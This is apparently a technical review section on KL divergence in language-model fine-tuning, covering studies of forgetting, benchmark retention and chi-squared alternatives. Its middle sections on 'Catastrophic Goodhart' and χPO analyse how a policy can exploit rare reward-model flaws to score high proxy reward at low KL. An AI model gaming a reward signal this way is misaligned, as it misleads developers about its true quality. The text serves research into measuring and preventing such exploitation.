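Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that KL predicted losses on other prompts, even though it doesn't limit them. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example responses, with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

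Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones, while supervised fine-tuning to the same accuracy reduced performance on the old tasks. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic function of the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied the relationship between KL and forgetting more closely in a small image network, because training language models to convergence hundreds of times would have taken too much compute. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained further only on the digits. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions had perfect accuracy. KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Reinforcement learning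 and two versions of supervised training all fell on the same curve, so methods at the same KL forgot about the same amount. A comparison at equal KL holds forgetting equal only when this is true.

Another experiment tested whether changing the KL divergence changes forgetting. A network was trained with supervised learning on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy at the smallest possible KL. It forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes only from a three-layer network.

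These experiments measured KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite direction from the one on a win-rate graph. The direction matters when a policy stops doing something it used to do. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of answer half the time, and the tuned policy gives it once in a million. KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.69 nats, but KL(π_ref‖π) is 6.2 nats because it averages over the reference policy's answers. In the image network, the direction used on win-rate graphs did almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%.

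### Later tests of the relationship

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but their results show a weaker link with KL. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average loss on other tasks, including two safety datasets. They compared GRPO with supervised training on either the model's own correct responses or those of a larger model. Some of the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were:

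| Training task | Method | KL(π_ref‖π) | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| General knowledge | Supervised, own responses | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | Supervised, larger model's responses | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Arithmetic | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO on arithmetic moved the model more than ten times as far from the reference policy as supervised training on its own general-knowledge answers did, but the model lost only about a fifteenth as much. Across all 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation between KL and the amount lost was 0.52. The rank correlation was 0.54, so a few extreme values don't explain why the correlation is so modest.

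A win-rate graph normally uses one starting model and one set of prompts, which should make KL more informative. With both fixed, GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest loss in all six cases. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL lost less in four of the six. A much lower KL therefore went with a smaller loss, but KL was not a reliable way to rank methods that moved by similar amounts. Among the six GRPO runs, KL ranged from 0.4 to 70.6, yet no loss exceeded 1.6 points, and the run with the largest KL improved slightly on the other tasks.

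Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on fresh responses. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when they generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) found no consistent relationship in another kind of training, in which models learn new facts from documents. It compared KL on the training documents with how much the models lost in mathematics and instruction following. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.54. Each used only six points, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The results therefore neither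 confirm the relationship nor rule it out.

Two other experiments also gave mixed evidence. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models for safety, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with many different settings. Safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as KL per token grew. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured the distance between output distributions with maximum mean discrepancy instead of KL. Two models had almost identical distances, but one retained 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%.

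More training with one method tends to increase both KL and forgetting, so a correlation between them is unsurprising. Comparing methods at equal KL requires this relationship to hold across methods too, and the evidence for that is weaker. Most of these experiments also trained models on correct answers or documents, so they don't directly show how much forgetting PPO and DPO cause at the same KL when models are trained on human preferences.

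### High proxy reward at low KL

A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that a rise in the proxy reward reflects a real improvement. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality, which lies between 0 and 1, plus an error. One in a billion responses from the reference policy triggers a flaw that adds 10,000 to the proxy reward. A policy that raises the share of these responses to 1%, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains about 100 in average proxy reward. Its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, and its average true quality changes by at most 0.01.

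Raising the share of some responses from ε to α adds roughly α log(α/ε) nats of KL divergence and raises the average error by about α times the error of those responses. The increase per nat is roughly their error divided by log(α/ε), which has no limit if errors grow faster than log(1/ε) as responses become rarer. Such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

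*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying within any KL limit, however small. If true quality is light-tailed, the gain in quality must shrink to zero as the KL limit does. The paper also proves that weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality without limit when quality and the proxy's error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. But real errors probably depend on quality, so this result may not apply in practice.

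The heavy-tail theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* predicts that ordinary penalised training is more likely to end at a large KL divergence than at a tiny one. To check whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, the paper examines a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

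They also searched for text with an unusually high Starling score. The best example scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable. Using it for 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results make it seem unlikely that a policy could exploit these two models at a small KL divergence, but they can't rule it out. A flaw that occurs once in a billion responses would almost never appear in 16,000 samples, and a search can miss it too.

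Plotting win rates from an independent judge would reveal the exploit in the example. The policy's win rate would stay near 50%, because 99% of its responses come from the same distribution as before. The low KL divergence limits how much true quality can fall, but it doesn't ensure that quality improves.

### Chi-squared divergence as an alternative

KL gives little weight to the exploit because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself:

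$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

This average is 1 for the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, though some papers define it as half that. In the example with 10,000-point errors, the flawed responses became 10 million times more likely, so C is about 100,000.

A limit on C controls how much a reward model's errors can grow. Let e be the error and s its root-mean-square size on reference responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

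$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|\right] \le s\sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

If s is 0.1 and C is 4, the average size of the error on the aligned policy's responses is at most 0.2. This limit holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as s is finite.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, base the training method χPO on a version of this inequality. χPO changes one line of DPO, adding the probability ratio to the log ratio in the loss, which amounts to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together. They prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose responses the preference data cover well, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover every policy that training could produce.

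The example has four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent response, with a reward of 1, and a bad response, with a reward of 0, with probability 1/(2n) each. The remaining response is common and also has a reward of 0. The data may well contain neither rare response, so the reward model can confuse the two and give the bad one a reward of 1.

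With n = 1,000 and a penalty coefficient of 0.032, χPO's target policy gives the decent response 99.2% of the time and the bad one 0.8%. Its average true reward is 0.496 at a KL divergence of 0.70 nats. With a KL penalty alone and the same coefficient, the optimal policy gives the bad response almost every time. A larger coefficient lowers its KL divergence to 0.70 nats, where it gives the bad response 4% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.469. The chi-squared penalty therefore yields a higher true reward at equal KL in this example, but the difference is much smaller than at the same coefficient.

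Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline. The results, averaged over three seeds, included:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much less sensitive to long training and weak penalties, but the best win rates of the two methods were within the noise. χPO also had a lower KL divergence at the same β, so the table doesn't show which method is better at equal KL.

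Chi-squared divergence is less practical as the horizontal axis of a graph. If a policy is 10 nats from the reference and its log ratio is normally distributed, C is about 485 million. Half of that average comes from responses that the policy gives about four times in a million, so an ordinary sample would badly underestimate C. Best-of-n at the same KL divergence uses about 60,000 samples, and its C is about 30,000. Policies at equal KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in how much they amplify rare responses.

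### Best-of-n leaves the reference model intact

Training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so training it to write better summaries can affect its arithmetic. Best-of-n changes no weights, so the evidence on forgetting does not apply to it. A developer can use best-of-n for summaries and ordinary sampling for arithmetic, which leaves the model's arithmetic unchanged.

Even if best-of-n runs on every prompt, its KL divergence is guaranteed to be at most log n − (n − 1)/n on each one, including untested prompts. Trained models have no such guarantee. Best-of-n also makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the reward always prefers wrong answers, best-of-4 is still correct whenever all four samples are correct, which happens 66% of the time. The protection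 weakens as n grows, and best-of-16 would be correct only 19% of the time.

Two methods with the same KL divergence on an evaluation set can therefore carry different risks. Best-of-4 stays within 0.64 nats of the reference policy on every prompt, while a trained model with a KL of 0.64 nats on the evaluation set could be many nats away on other prompts. A graph of win rate against KL does not show this advantage of best-of-4.

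### Testing retained abilities directly

Comparing benchmark scores before and after training measures what a model loses without relying on KL. Padmanabhan and colleagues did this with seven benchmarks, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on synthetic news articles. After ordinary fine-tuning, its score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% on hard mathematics and from 80.7% to 65.8% on instruction following, but only from 53.7% to 52.3% on a collection of reasoning tasks. With a KL penalty, the mathematics score still fell to 27.6%.

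The losses were largest for skills that the model had gained after its initial training on general text. In three of the four models tested, the correlation between that gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98. A single KL value could not have shown which skills were at risk.

A limit on the drop in these scores can also replace the limit on KL. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the checkpoint that had learned the most new facts while losing no more than about 5 points on each of three benchmarks. With this limit, the same model answered 36.3% of questions about the new facts correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, down from 40.9% without it. Their own method, which trains a model to predict text as well without the preceding context as with it, reached 44.2%. Alignment methods could likewise be compared by the highest win rate each reaches without exceeding an agreed loss of ability.

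Small benchmarks can miss moderate losses. HumanEval, a common programming test, has 164 problems, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points. Benchmarks of factual knowledge and reasoning can also miss damage to ordinary conversation. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on AlpacaEval. Its win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised fine-tuning, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

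Diversity needs a separate test because a model can become more accurate on its first attempt while losing alternative solutions. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) measured the share of training problems that models solved at least once in 32 attempts. During standard reinforcement learning on mathematics, this share fell even though the models kept learning to solve new problems. On programming problems, the estimated losses stayed small.

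In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) show how much a single win rate can leave out. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. A larger model judged factual accuracy, safety, conciseness and proactivity, which here means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. They measured diversity by comparing 16 responses to each prompt.

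DPO and KTO were the most factually accurate on prompts unlike the training data. PPO and DPO were the safest, and PPO best combined conciseness with proactivity. ORPO's safety score dropped sharply on unfamiliar prompts, which a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed. The safety score counted both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, so a model could not score well by refusing everything. But the comparison did not match the methods by KL or win rate, so some of these differences may reflect how far each model had moved from the reference policy.

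KL divergence can still add information when it is measured on the tasks that the model is supposed to retain, not on those used for training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures it this way. A large value can reveal a change in behaviour that the model's final answers on a benchmark do not show, and the benchmark can show whether the change did any harm.
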